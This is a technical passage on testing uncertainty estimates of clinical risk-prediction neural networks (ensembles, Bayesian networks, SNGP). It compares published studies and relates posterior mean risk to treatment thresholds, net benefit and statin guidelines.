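Cooling to 0.53 makes the interval exactly right for C and moves D's further from the truth.

A hospital that tunes the temperature on ordinary validation patients will usually tune it for patients like C. Log loss depends only on a patient's average predicted risk. The exact posterior gives an average risk of 9.0% for C and 17.9% for D, while the mean-field approximation gives both patients 9.5% at $T = 1$ and 9.0% at $T = 0.53$. If the exact averages match the true event rates, cooling lowers the loss by about 0.0002 nats for each patient like C and raises it by about 0.006 for each patient like D. Cooling therefore lowers the average loss when fewer than about one patient in thirty resembles D.

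The difference would be hard to detect in the validation data. With 10,000 patients, one in a hundred of them like D, the total advantage of cooling is about 1.4 nats, less than the chance variation of about 2. Accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues used to choose their training settings, would not change, because every predicted risk stays below 50%.

Cold temperatures are favoured much more strongly when there are many correlated variables. Odgers and colleagues simulated data in which 1,024 variables all moved together. On familiar cases, the mean-field approximation at $T = 1$ predicted far worse than the single most probable set of weights, and setting the temperature too low worsened predictions much less than setting it too high. In the version with two variables, a temperature above 1 was best on unfamiliar cases.

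A better check is to tune the temperature twice, once on ordinary patients and once on a held-out group from one end of the age or kidney function range. If the best temperature is 0.5 for the ordinary patients and 5 for the held-out group, no single temperature suits both.

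## Tests of uncertainty estimates on patient records

Tuning a temperature on held-out patients requires a score, and the usual scores (log loss, AUROC and calibration error) depend only on each patient's posterior mean risk. A network can do well on all three while its intervals are far too narrow or far too wide. The phrase "calibrated uncertainty" makes this problem easy to miss because it can refer to either the mean risks or the intervals.

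### Calibrated risks and accurate intervals

The phrase can mean that predicted risks match event rates, which is calibration in the usual clinical sense. It can also mean that the intervals are accurate, so that about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the patient's true risk. (Statisticians call this coverage, but it has nothing to do with the share of cases kept in selective prediction.)

Researchers can check predicted risks against the outcomes of groups of patients, but they cannot check the intervals this way. Suppose two networks each give 1,000 patients a posterior mean risk of 10%, but the first gives every patient an interval of 8% to 12% and the second gives every patient an interval of 1% to 35%. If 100 of the patients die, both networks are perfectly calibrated and have the same log loss. The second network's intervals are needlessly wide if the true risks are all close to 10%,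 but if the true risks are scattered between 1% and 35%, most of the first network's intervals exclude the patient's true risk.

A single outcome cannot test an interval either. Patient B's runs from 0.9% to 49%, and B's death or survival would be compatible with any risk in that range. Outcomes for several people with the same risk would help, because the probability that two of them both die depends on the spread of the risk distribution:

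$$P(\text{both die}) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

B's posterior mean risk $\bar p$ is about 12.7%. If B's true risk were known to be 12.7%, two patients with B's record would both die 1.6% of the time. Under B's risk distribution, the probability is 3.2%. Telling these figures apart would take several hundred pairs of patients with identical records, and detailed hospital records almost never repeat.

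A patient in a mortality study has only one outcome, so there is no observed frequency for that patient. Image researchers can get around this by using datasets in which many people labelled each picture, which gives every picture its own observed frequency. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares SNGP, deep ensembles, dropout and other methods on ten such datasets.

Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that shows how the two meanings differ. Its researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to build a reference posterior, then compared it with several approximations that needed less computation. Some approximations had too little variance but still had about the same log-likelihood on test data as the reference. Barreñada and colleagues found something similar with their ovarian cancer models. The average AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 and calibration barely changed, whether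 they varied only the training sample or also the type of model, the measurements and the hospital. But for one of the 100 patients, the range that held 95% of the estimates was 99 percentage points wide.

### What indirect tests can detect

Since nobody observes a patient's true risk, researchers use indirect tests. One is simulation. The researcher chooses the true risk of every invented patient, generates outcomes, fits the network and counts how many intervals contain the true risk. In the example with two kidney tests, the mean-field 95% interval would contain the true risk 99.3% of the time for patients like C, whose tests agree, and 46% of the time for patients like D, whose tests disagree. If one patient in a hundred resembled D, the overall figure would be 98.8%, so the intervals would look cautious despite the poor result for patients like D. Researchers therefore have to report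 simulation results separately for different kinds of patient. Simulations also miss problems that their designers did not include, such as a miscoded variable or a change in hospital practice.

Another test ranks patients by uncertainty and checks whether predictions are worse for the more uncertain ones. The theory does not support this test, because when the posterior is right, expected log loss depends on the mean risk and not on the spread. If patient B's risk distribution is right, B's expected log loss is 0.38, the same as for a patient whose risk is certainly 12.7%. A patient whose risk is certainly 50% has no model uncertainty but a log loss of 0.69. A measure of model uncertainty can therefore rank errors well simply because it is larger for patients with risks nearer 50%.

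The third test uses unfamiliar patients. Researchers leave a group out of the training data and measure how often its members have higher uncertainty than ordinary test patients (the AUROC). *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) argues that a good uncertainty estimate should be higher for patients whom the training data represent poorly, because a model is unlikely to be reliable for them. This test checks only the order of the uncertainties, so dividing every standard deviation by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged and make every interval far too narrow. The test also assumes that the excluded group is unfamiliar, when its members may have much the same measurements as everyone else.

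### Two hundred networks, one patient

An influential 2020 study by Dusenberry and colleagues showed that networks with similar group measures can give the same patient very different risks. They trained 200 copies of their mortality network on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed. On test patients, the copies had an average AUROC of 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and an average calibration error of 1.6 percentage points. A hospital choosing by these measures could have picked any of them. For some patients, however, the copies' predicted risks of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

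That figure is a range, which tends to grow with the number of networks, so ranges from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable. For a normal distribution, the range averages about 5.5 standard deviations for 200 draws and 2.3 for five. A range of 57.5 points across 200 networks therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, which is still large. The disagreement between copies shows how much the random start and the order of training affect the result. It is not a posterior, and all 200 copies used the same records.

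The team also trained single networks with Bayesian weights in different layers and tested them on MIMIC-III and on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States. In these networks, the embeddings are lists of numbers that represent medications, laboratory results and words.

| Weights with a distribution | AUROC, MIMIC-III | Log loss, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, eICU |
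|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ensemble of 200) | 0.864 | 0.205 | 0.787 | 0.244 |
| Embeddings | 0.861 | 0.206 | 0.773 | 0.162 |
| Output layer | 0.857 | 0.225 | 0.758 | 0.181 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.171 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.215 | 0.781 | 0.158 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.210 | 0.782 | 0.154 |

Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian networks match or beat the ensemble on log loss. On eICU, this conclusion depends on the ensemble's test loss of 0.244. That figure may be a misprint, because the ensemble's validation loss was 0.144 and no other model's loss rose by more than 0.017 from validation to test.

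The network with Bayesian embeddings needed 7.2 million parameters, while the 200 copies together needed about 1.2 billion. Dusenberry and colleagues judged that the two captured similar uncertainty by comparing histograms for four patients. The Bayesian embeddings provide a more direct check. The ten words with the most certain embeddings were mostly common ones such as "the" and "and", each of which appeared more than 32,000 times in the clinical notes. The ten least certain appeared between 112 and 515 times. Variational inference should produce this pattern, because a weight that the data rarely inform stays close to its prior.

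Uncertainty also rose steadily with age, from newborns through four groups of adults, and was slightly higher in women than in men. Death rates followed the same pattern. All the measures in this comparison were on the risk scale, where the same uncertainty in the logit produces a wider spread at a risk of 20% than at 5%. Older patients could therefore have more uncertain risks even if the network had learned as much about them as about younger patients. Copies of the network that ranked men's risks better tended to rank women's worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between the two AUPRCs.

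### Patient groups left out of training

Later in 2020, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested in *Trust Issues* whether uncertainty estimates could identify patients unlike those in the training data. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, and described each by 588 numbers computed from its first 48 hours. They compared ordinary networks, three kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop, along with two simple methods that ignore outcomes and only score how different a record is from the training data.

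Ulmer and colleagues first corrupted the records by multiplying one randomly chosen variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. Most networks became less uncertain as the factor grew, so their detection AUROC fell well below 0.5. This can happen because a ReLU network's logit changes linearly far from the data, so a huge value gives a huge logit, which the sigmoid turns into a risk near 0 or 1. Suppose the corruption moves a patient's mean logit from −2.4 to −24 and its standard deviation from 0.2 to 2. The logit is then ten times as uncertain, but nearly every draw gives a risk below one in a hundred million. They measured uncertainty on the risk scale, where these draws are almost identical.

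They then excluded clinically meaningful groups from training, such as patients with epilepsy or kidney failure, or all emergency admissions. The uncertainty estimates reliably detected only newborns. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, detection was close to chance, and the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for test patients overall. A hospital that trained its network on planned admissions would have received poor predictions for emergency patients without any useful warning.

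The last experiment treated one database as unfamiliar to a network trained on the other. The two simple methods detected the difference best. Bayes by Backprop and one kind of ensemble did fairly well when the networks were trained on MIMIC-III, but not when they were trained on the other database. But predictions of death transferred well between the databases, so failing to detect the difference did little harm here. Differences between two groups' records do not always make predictions worse.

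Bayes by Backprop had an AUROC of only 0.63 for predicting death on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, even after an extensive search for good settings. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its occasional success at detection came from underfitting. A network that has learned little from the data can be uncertain about everyone, so it will be uncertain about some of the right patients by luck.

### Rankings that follow predicted risk

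Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, used transformers to predict death in hospital for 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III. An ensemble of 33 networks had an AUROC of 0.868, and a model with two Bayesian layers had an AUROC of 0.862. Both were well calibrated after an adjustment step. To test how well the models ranked patients by uncertainty, the researchers then discarded the half of the patients with the highest uncertainty and measured how the AUROC changed for the rest.

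| Measure of uncertainty | Ensemble | Bayesian network | Ensemble, adjusted for predicted risk | Bayesian network, adjusted for predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the predictions | +0.075 | +0.073 | – | – |
| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Spread of the logit | −0.056 | −0.092 | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Mutual information and the spread of the logit are both meant to measure model uncertainty, but discarding patients by each had opposite effects. Mutual information is small for patients with extreme predicted risks, because the sigmoid compresses differences between logits there. Discarding patients with high values therefore removes mostly those with intermediate risks, who are the hardest to classify. The spread of the logit was largest at extreme risks, so discarding by this measure removed the easy cases. To separate these effects from model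 uncertainty, Lindenmeyer and colleagues grouped patients by predicted risk and rescaled the uncertainty within each group, so that discarding affected every group equally. Discarding then had hardly any benefit (last two columns).

One study concluded that disagreement between models carried no information about which patients the models were wrong about, and that common Bayesian methods underestimate model uncertainty. The experiment cannot establish that the methods underestimate uncertainty, because an exact posterior would probably give the same result. If the posterior is right, about 10% of patients with a posterior mean risk of 10% die, whether their risk distributions are narrow or wide. Discarding the patients with wide distributions at each mean risk therefore leaves predicted risks and event rates unchanged, so the AUROC barely moves. Near-zero changes in AUROC are compatible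 with both useless and perfect uncertainty estimates.

The paper also warns that such models are overconfident when patients differ from the training data. All the patients in its clinical experiment came from the same database, so this warning rests on an argument and a small demonstration. A ReLU network's output is made of connected straight lines. Where the data have a gap, nothing in training requires more than joining the two sides, so networks with different random starts join them in nearly the same way. In the demonstration, a curve passed through clusters of points at alternating heights. When the researchers left out some clusters during training, the fitted curve became a straight line across the gap. Similarly, in the experiments on the mean-field approximation, a 55-year-old between two well-studied age groups got too narrow an interval. An ensemble could be overconfident in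 the same place, even though its networks train independently, because they would all cross the gap similarly.

The effect of discarding patients also depends on the number discarded. Lindenmeyer and colleagues discarded at most half of the patients to avoid small samples. In the MedCertAIn study, Lechuga López and colleagues averaged results over rejection rates up to 99%, and discarding patients by entropy lowered MedFuse's AUROC. The selective AUROC of their Bayesian network with a standard prior had a standard error of 0.034 across five random starts, so the same method can rank patients noticeably differently from one training run to the next.

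### Prostate cancer deaths and three kinds of uncertainty

The most detailed clinical comparison of model uncertainty comes from the same group in Leipzig. Blattmann and colleagues used data from an American cancer screening trial with about 77,000 male participants. Their study included the 7,664 men who developed prostate cancer and met its criteria. Within 13 years of diagnosis, 536 of them (7.0%) had died of prostate cancer, 2,474 had died of something else, and 4,654 were still alive. The models predicted death from prostate cancer within this period using 34 variables, including tumour stage, Gleason score (a grade of how abnormal the cells look), PSA history, treatment and other illnesses. The study counted deaths from other causes as no event.

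Blattmann and colleagues compared a Bayesian network, an ensemble of 500 networks and SNGP, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They sorted the men by model uncertainty (the variance of the logit) and computed the average log loss in a sliding window containing a third of the men.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration error (points) | Log loss as model uncertainty rises |
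|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.863 | 0.420 | 1.1 | Falls |
| Ensemble of 500 | 0.857 | 0.423 | 1.1 | Falls |
| SNGP | 0.863 | 0.420 | 1.1 | Rises |

The Bayesian network, the ensemble and SNGP performed about equally well on the usual measures. The paper reports identical AUROC and AUPRC for the Bayesian network and SNGP, including the standard deviations, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. But the Bayesian network and the ensemble were more accurate for men with higher model uncertainty. Both often gave high model uncertainty to men with extreme predicted risks and lower model uncertainty to men with intermediate ones. Only SNGP's model uncertainty increased with the prediction error. Total uncertainty, which is high when a man's mean logit is close to the logit of the base rate, increased with the error for all three methods.

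### The curvature of the loss

Blattmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shape of the log loss. The curvature of a patient's log loss with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, and a Laplace approximation turns curvature into variance. For $n$ patients with identical records and a risk of $p$, ignoring the prior,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{logit}) \approx \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to 100 identical patients.

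| Risk | Standard deviation of the logit | 95% interval for the risk | Standard deviation of the risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.71 | 0.5% to 7.6% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 40% to 60% | 5.0 |

The logit is much more uncertain at 2%, although both rows have the same number of patients. For a yes/no outcome, a measure based on the logit's variance therefore reflects data uncertainty as well as the amount of data. When most patients are at low risk, this measure is largest for those with the smallest log loss, as happened with the Bayesian network and the ensemble.

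Blattmann and colleagues call the high variance at extreme risks artificial inflation, but the formula follows from Bayes' rule, and an exact posterior would show the same inflation. Two deaths among 100 patients leave the odds uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, while 50 deaths among 100 leave them uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. On the risk scale, the group with 50 deaths is the more uncertain one. A ranking by logit variance can therefore contradict a ranking by risk variance without either being wrong.

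The variance formula that Liu and colleagues published for SNGP classification includes a factor of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ for each training patient. Blattmann and colleagues, however, say that SNGP's variance depends only on distance from the training data and not on the predicted risks, which is true of a Gaussian process with normal noise. Either the version fitted to the prostate data left the factor out or its effect was too small to notice. If the factor was missing, SNGP treated 100 men with a risk of 2% as being as informative about the logit as 100 men with a risk of 50%. Its uncertainty would then be a cleaner measure of how many similar men there were, but a less accurate approximation of the posterior.

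### A simulated dataset with two variables

Sparse data and mixed outcomes may overlap in the prostate records, so Blattmann and colleagues also built a two-variable dataset that separates the two. The probability of the event changes steadily along one variable and the number of training points changes steadily along the other, so the noise in the outcomes is unrelated to the amount of data. The test points cover the whole area evenly.

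SNGP's uncertainty was higher where training data were sparse and hardly changed with noise in the outcomes. The uncertainty of the Bayesian network and the ensemble followed that noise closely but varied only weakly with the amount of data. SNGP was also the only method whose predictions moved towards 50% where data were sparse.

This experiment is the best evidence for their conclusion because it measures the amount of data directly, but it favours a distance-based method. With only two variables, distance is easy to define, and "unfamiliar" means almost the same as "far from other points". The 34 prostate variables mix stages, ages and yes/no answers, so SNGP has to rely on distances in a hidden layer that the network learned for predicting deaths.

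Blattmann and colleagues also judged the methods against an ideal in which noise does not affect model uncertainty. But noise does affect model uncertainty under an exact posterior over logits, as the table for 100 patients shows. With only two variables, they could have used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to obtain a reference posterior and see how much of the dependence on noise was error.

### How much the prostate result supports SNGP

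All three methods had a calibration error of about one percentage point. Where predictions are calibrated, the average log loss of any group equals the average entropy of its predicted risks. The expected loss is 0.06 for a man with a risk of 1% and 0.25 for a man with a risk of 7%. The upward curve for SNGP and the downward curves for the other two may therefore reflect only which men each method was uncertain about. SNGP tends to move poorly supported predictions away from the extremes, so its uncertain men would have higher predicted risks, and so higher losses, even if its uncertainty gave a clinician no information beyond the predicted risk. Men with advanced tumours are also fewer, so they are likely to be further from the rest of the data.

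Calibration over the whole cohort does not guarantee calibration among the third of men for whom SNGP's uncertainty was highest. A calibration curve for that third would be more informative than their log loss, since it would show whether their predicted risks were miscalibrated. Adjusting for predicted risk, as in the 2024 paper, would also have helped to separate the two explanations.

The Bayesian network in the comparison used a radial distribution instead of the standard mean-field one. Each draw picks a random direction for all the weights in a layer and then a random distance from their means. In a layer of 1,000 weights, a mean-field draw lies about 32 standard deviations from the means, while a radial draw lies on average less than one away. Training can compensate with larger standard deviations, but the two may still behave differently, so results for this network may not carry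 over to Bayes by Backprop or IVON. Blattmann and colleagues say that the study doesn't provide a definitive ranking, because they tested a few architectures on one clinical task.

### Agreement, disagreement and a second hospital

The other evidence for SNGP on patient records comes largely from the same group. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) again predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, comparing SNGP with an ensemble, each built from several transformers. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.855 and the ensemble 0.858. To create unfamiliar patients, they replaced part of each record with random numbers or with entries from other patients. They flagged a record as unfamiliar if its uncertainty exceeded that of 70% of ordinary test patients.

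| Altered records | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

At this threshold, 30% of ordinary patients would also trigger a warning, so a score unrelated to the alterations would miss 70% of the altered records. Both methods missed fewer than that, and SNGP missed fewer than the other method. Records with swapped entries are the more realistic test, because each value is plausible and only the combination is odd. But Lindenmeyer and colleagues warn that the swaps may create combinations that no real patient has, and that in practice such records would usually be data entry errors. They also note that SNGP's guarantee about distances does not hold for the attention layers of a transformer, which may explain some of the misses.

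Li and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion on British primary-care records. They compared Bayesian embeddings with two Gaussian process output layers and with their own combination of the two approaches. All predicted about equally well, with AUROCs for heart failure between 0.93 and 0.95. The Gaussian process methods were better at avoiding overconfident wrong predictions. But among patients predicted to develop a disease at a 50% cut-off, only the methods with Bayesian embeddings had clearly more spread for wrong predictions than for correct ones. With a Gaussian process alone, the spread was about the same for both or even higher for correct predictions.

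The sigmoid can distort this test too. Correct positive predictions tend to have risks further above 50% than incorrect ones, and at those higher risks the same uncertainty in the logit produces less spread in the risk. A method could therefore pass by giving every patient the same logit uncertainty. The Gaussian process layers also lacked SNGP's protection against feature collapse, so their failure is not direct evidence against SNGP. The two studies used different tests and favoured opposite methods, and predicted risk could explain much of the result in both.

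In the low-rank experiments on MIMIC-III, the mean-field network separated newborns from adults better than a deep ensemble did, which is some evidence against the claim that Bayesian networks cannot recognise unfamiliar patients. Newborns were also the only group that stood out in tests by Ulmer and colleagues, which suggests that the choice of group matters at least as much as the choice of method.

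External validation, which tests a finished model on patients from elsewhere, is the usual safeguard for predicted risks, but its results are harder to interpret for uncertainty. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* trained its models on patients from one radiotherapy trial and applied them unchanged to an independent cohort. Neither model uncertainty nor data uncertainty rose substantially, which the paper interprets as a sign that the estimates remained stable and the model generalises.

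If the new patients were truly different, Ulmer and colleagues would expect a good method to become less certain, but they found networks that stayed confident about patients whose risks they ranked badly. Stable uncertainty is reassuring only if the new patients resemble the old ones or the predictions remain accurate for them. The pneumonitis model's ranking of patients held up in the second cohort, which supports treating its stable uncertainty as reassuring. But a model that could not detect a new population would produce the same stable uncertainty.

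A hospital with a large archive could test its intervals more directly. It could train the network on 500 patients, record the intervals for a separate test group, then train it on 40,000 patients and count how many of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. Riley and colleagues' heart attack data would allow this comparison, since they fitted models to 500 and to 40,830 patients. Unlike log loss, AUROC and rankings by error, this test checks the width of the intervals. It covers only the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, because the larger model's estimates are not the true risks and both models use the same variables and hospitals.

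## Treatment thresholds and the posterior mean risk

An interval that is too narrow or too wide harms a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. Many treatments are either given or not, and the usual rule is to treat when the patient's risk is above a treatment threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed in 1975 how to derive this threshold from the treatment's harms and benefits.

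### From harms and benefits to a threshold

Suppose treatment does an amount of good $B$ for a patient who would otherwise have the event, and an amount of harm $H$ to a patient who would not. For a patient with risk $p$, the average effect of treating is $pB - (1-p)H$, which is positive when

$$p > z = \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

A doctor who would accept nine needless treatments to treat one patient who would otherwise have the event has $B = 9H$ and a threshold of 10%. $B$ also depends on how well the treatment works. If a drug prevents a quarter of events, and preventing one event is worth 36 needless treatments, $B$ is again $9H$. A drug with the same side effects that prevented half of events would lower the threshold to 5.3%.

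Dividing the average effect by $B$ gives the net benefit of treating. Its unit is one true positive, meaning one treated patient who would have had the event. Since $H/B = z/(1-z)$,

$$\text{net benefit} = p - (1-p)\frac{z}{1-z} = \frac{p-z}{1-z}.$$

A model's net benefit at a treatment threshold $z$ is the number of true positives minus $z/(1-z)$ times the number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients will have the event and the threshold is 10%. A model that selects 200 patients for treatment, 45 of whom will have the event, has a net benefit of $45 - 155/9 \approx 28$ true positives per 1,000 patients. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and treating everyone has a net benefit of $70 - 930/9 \approx -33$ per 1,000.

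### The cost of miscalibration

If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 12% when their true risk is 6%, a doctor with a 10% threshold will treat them all. Of every 1,000, 60 would have had the event and 940 would not. At this threshold, nine false positives offset one true positive, so the 940 false positives offset $940/9 = 104$ true positives. Treating the group therefore produces a net loss equivalent to 44 true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with not treating. Underestimating risk can do as much harm or more. If the model gives 8% and the true risk is 16%, not treating forgoes a net benefit equivalent to 67 true positives per 1,000. But giving 40% to patients whose true risk is 20% does no harm at this threshold, because treatment is right either way.

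Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients at a time and distorted the risks of a perfectly calibrated model in four ways. Each distortion lowered net benefit. Some made the model worse than having no model:

- Overestimated risks could do worse than treating nobody, at thresholds above the event rate.
- Underestimated risks could do worse than treating everyone, at thresholds below the event rate.
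- Risks that were too extreme could do both.
- Risks that were too close to the event rate lowered net benefit but never took it below the better of the two default strategies.

The damage was smaller when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was near the event rate.

Their clinical example is a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes remaining after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. They fitted it to 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the predicted risks were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming everyone's tissue was benign. Between 65% and 90%, it did worse than assuming nobody's was. Recalibrating the risks removed both problems without changing how the patients ranked by risk.

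NICE Framingham also did worse than treating nobody at thresholds of about 20% and above, a range that includes its traditional cut-off.

### The Pooled Cohort Equations

American statin guidelines are a larger and more disputed case. For years they used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and recommended a statin at a risk of 7.5% or higher. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, followed 193,885 members of a Californian health plan for ten years. None had cardiovascular disease, diabetes or a recent statin prescription at the start.

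| Estimated risk | Average estimate | Observed, all patients | Observed, patients who took no statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |

By the third column, treating the middle group at a 7.5% threshold gives a net loss of 32 true positives per 1,000 patients. Treating the top group still gives a net gain of about 5 per 1,000, even though the estimates were twice the observed rate, because the observed rate of 8.0% is just above the threshold.

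The conclusion about the middle group reverses in the last column. Nearly half of the patients started a statin during the ten years, and statins prevent some of the events that the equations predict. A score for deciding whether to prescribe a statin should estimate the risk without one. Among patients who never took a statin, the estimates were close to the observed rates except at the highest risks, and treating the middle group gains about 9 per 1,000.

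But that column probably overstates the risk. Lee and colleagues counted as exposed anyone who collected at least one statin prescription before an event. People who had a heart attack in the first year had much less time to collect one than people who stayed well for ten years, so early events fall disproportionately into the unexposed group. The middle group's true untreated risk probably lies between 4.5% and 8.3%, so this study does not show whether the equations led doctors to overtreat that group.

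According to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026), the equations overestimated risk by 40% to 50%. The new guideline replaces them with a score called PREVENT. In Lee and colleagues' data, PREVENT ranked patients no better than the equations did (an AUROC of 0.723 against 0.725), so the change is almost entirely in calibration. The correction may go too far, since among patients who took no statin, those with PREVENT estimates between 7.5% and 10% had an observed rate of 13.5%.

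*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that switching to the PREVENT equations while keeping the old treatment threshold would have cut statin eligibility by 78.2% among 36,430 primary care patients at Vanderbilt who were not already on a statin. The guideline lowered its thresholds when it adopted the new equations. Doctors should now start treatment at an estimated risk of 5% and may reasonably do so from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) gives two reasons for the 3% threshold. In trials, the benefit of statins exceeded their potential harm from about that event rate, and the threshold makes about as many Americans candidates for a statin as 5% did on the old score. Only the first reason weighs benefit against harm, since keeping the number of candidates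 stable doesn't show that 3% is the right threshold.

### Why the mean decides

All of these calculations treat a group's risk as a known number. With a distribution of risks, the doctor still has to choose one action. If the options are to treat or not to treat, the expected net benefit of treating is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{p-z}{1-z}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]-z}{1-z},$$

and that of not treating is zero. Net benefit is a straight-line function of $p$, so its average depends on the distribution only through the posterior mean risk $\mathbb{E}[p]$. The best decision is to treat when the posterior mean risk is at least $z$. Two patients with the same mean should get the same treatment, however different their intervals.

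The result assumes that there are only two options. Ordering a further test adds a third, which *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) handles with two thresholds instead of one. The result also assumes that $B$ and $H$ already express how much the doctor and patient dread each outcome. A cautious doctor who compares the upper end of the interval with the threshold therefore counts that caution twice.

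The rule can recommend treating a patient whose risk is probably below the threshold. Patient B's logit has a mean of −2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the probability that B's true risk exceeds 10% is only 43%. But B's risk may be far above 10% and cannot be far below it. Averaged over B's distribution, risks above the threshold contribute a gain of about 63 true positives per 1,000 such patients, and risks below it contribute a loss of about 33. Treating therefore gains about 30, the same result the formula gives for a posterior mean of 12.7%.

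### Plug-in risk and posterior mean risk

Patients A and B both have a plug-in risk of 8.3%. Because the sigmoid is curved, the posterior mean is higher for both, and much higher for B. B's risk is 23.1% one standard deviation above the central logit and 2.7% one standard deviation below it. These two risks average 12.9%, although their logits average −2.4, which corresponds to a risk of 8.3%. Above a plug-in risk of 50%, the sigmoid curves the other way, so averaging lowers the risk. If the posterior of the logit is normal and centred on the plug-in value, averaging always moves the risk towards 50%, and a wider distribution moves it further.

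No exact formula exists for this average, but the approximation that MacKay proposed in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* in 1992 is simple enough for a pocket calculator. It starts by replacing the sigmoid with a curve of nearly the same shape, the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$\sigma(f) \approx \Phi(\lambda f), \qquad \lambda^2 = \pi/8.$$

This value of $\lambda$ gives both curves the same slope, 1/4, at $f = 0$. Now $\Phi(\lambda f)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ is below $\lambda f$. If $f$ is itself normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then $\varepsilon - \lambda f$ is normal with mean $-\lambda\mu$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 s^2$. The probability that it is negative is

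$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\mu}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 s^2}}\right).$$

Changing $\Phi$ back into the sigmoid gives MacKay's result,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(f)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

The formula shrinks the logit towards zero by dividing it by a factor that depends only on the spread. This factor is 1.008 for patient A, whose risk rises to 8.5%, and 1.25 for patient B, whose risk rises to 12.8%. At a 10% threshold, only B should get the treatment, although a doctor using the plug-in risks would treat neither.

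The direction of the shift is less certain in practice, because a posterior need not be centred on the plug-in logit. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gave him 5.1%. When they repeated the model fitting on resampled data, his risks had a median of 4.3% and a mean of 4.7%. Averaging thus lowered his estimate to below his threshold. If his true risk is 4.7%, the net benefit of a biopsy is about −3 per 1,000. When a decision flips because the estimate is close to the threshold, the loss is usually small. The loss from B's flip is ten times as large because the distribution is so wide.

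### When the spread is wrong

Using the posterior mean protects B only if the network estimates the spread of B's logit correctly. In the table, B's central logit stays at −2.4 while its standard deviation varies.

| Standard deviation of the logit | Posterior mean risk | MacKay's approximation | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 8.5% | Do not treat |
| 0.6 | 9.5% | 9.6% | Do not treat |
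| 0.8 | 10.3% | 10.5% | Treat |
| 1.2 | 12.7% | 12.8% | Treat |
| 2.4 | 20.9% | 20.9% | Treat |

The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.7. An approximation that halved B's standard deviation would leave B untreated, and one that quadrupled A's would lead to A being treated unnecessarily, at a loss of about 17 true positives per 1,000 patients like A.

Errors of this size arose in the kidney example, where the mean-field approximation lowered patient D's posterior mean risk from 17.9% to 9.5%. At a 10% treatment threshold, the approximation would leave D untreated and lose a net 88 true positives per 1,000 such patients. Patient C's mean was below 10% with or without the approximation, so the overstated uncertainty would not have changed C's treatment.

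The prior can change the treatment decision even when the posterior is computed exactly. For the patient on the drug that the training hospital never prescribed, the posterior mean risk is 9.9% with scaled output weights, just below the treatment threshold, and 37% with unscaled N(0,1) output weights.

The centre of the prior matters even more for unfamiliar patients. In the earlier Gaussian process example, MacKay's formula gives the patient two length scales from the low-risk group a posterior mean risk of 8.7% under a prior centred on the base rate and 39% under one centred on a logit of zero. With a zero-centred prior, as in standard SNGP, the estimated risk for almost any sufficiently unusual patient will therefore exceed any treatment threshold well below 50%.

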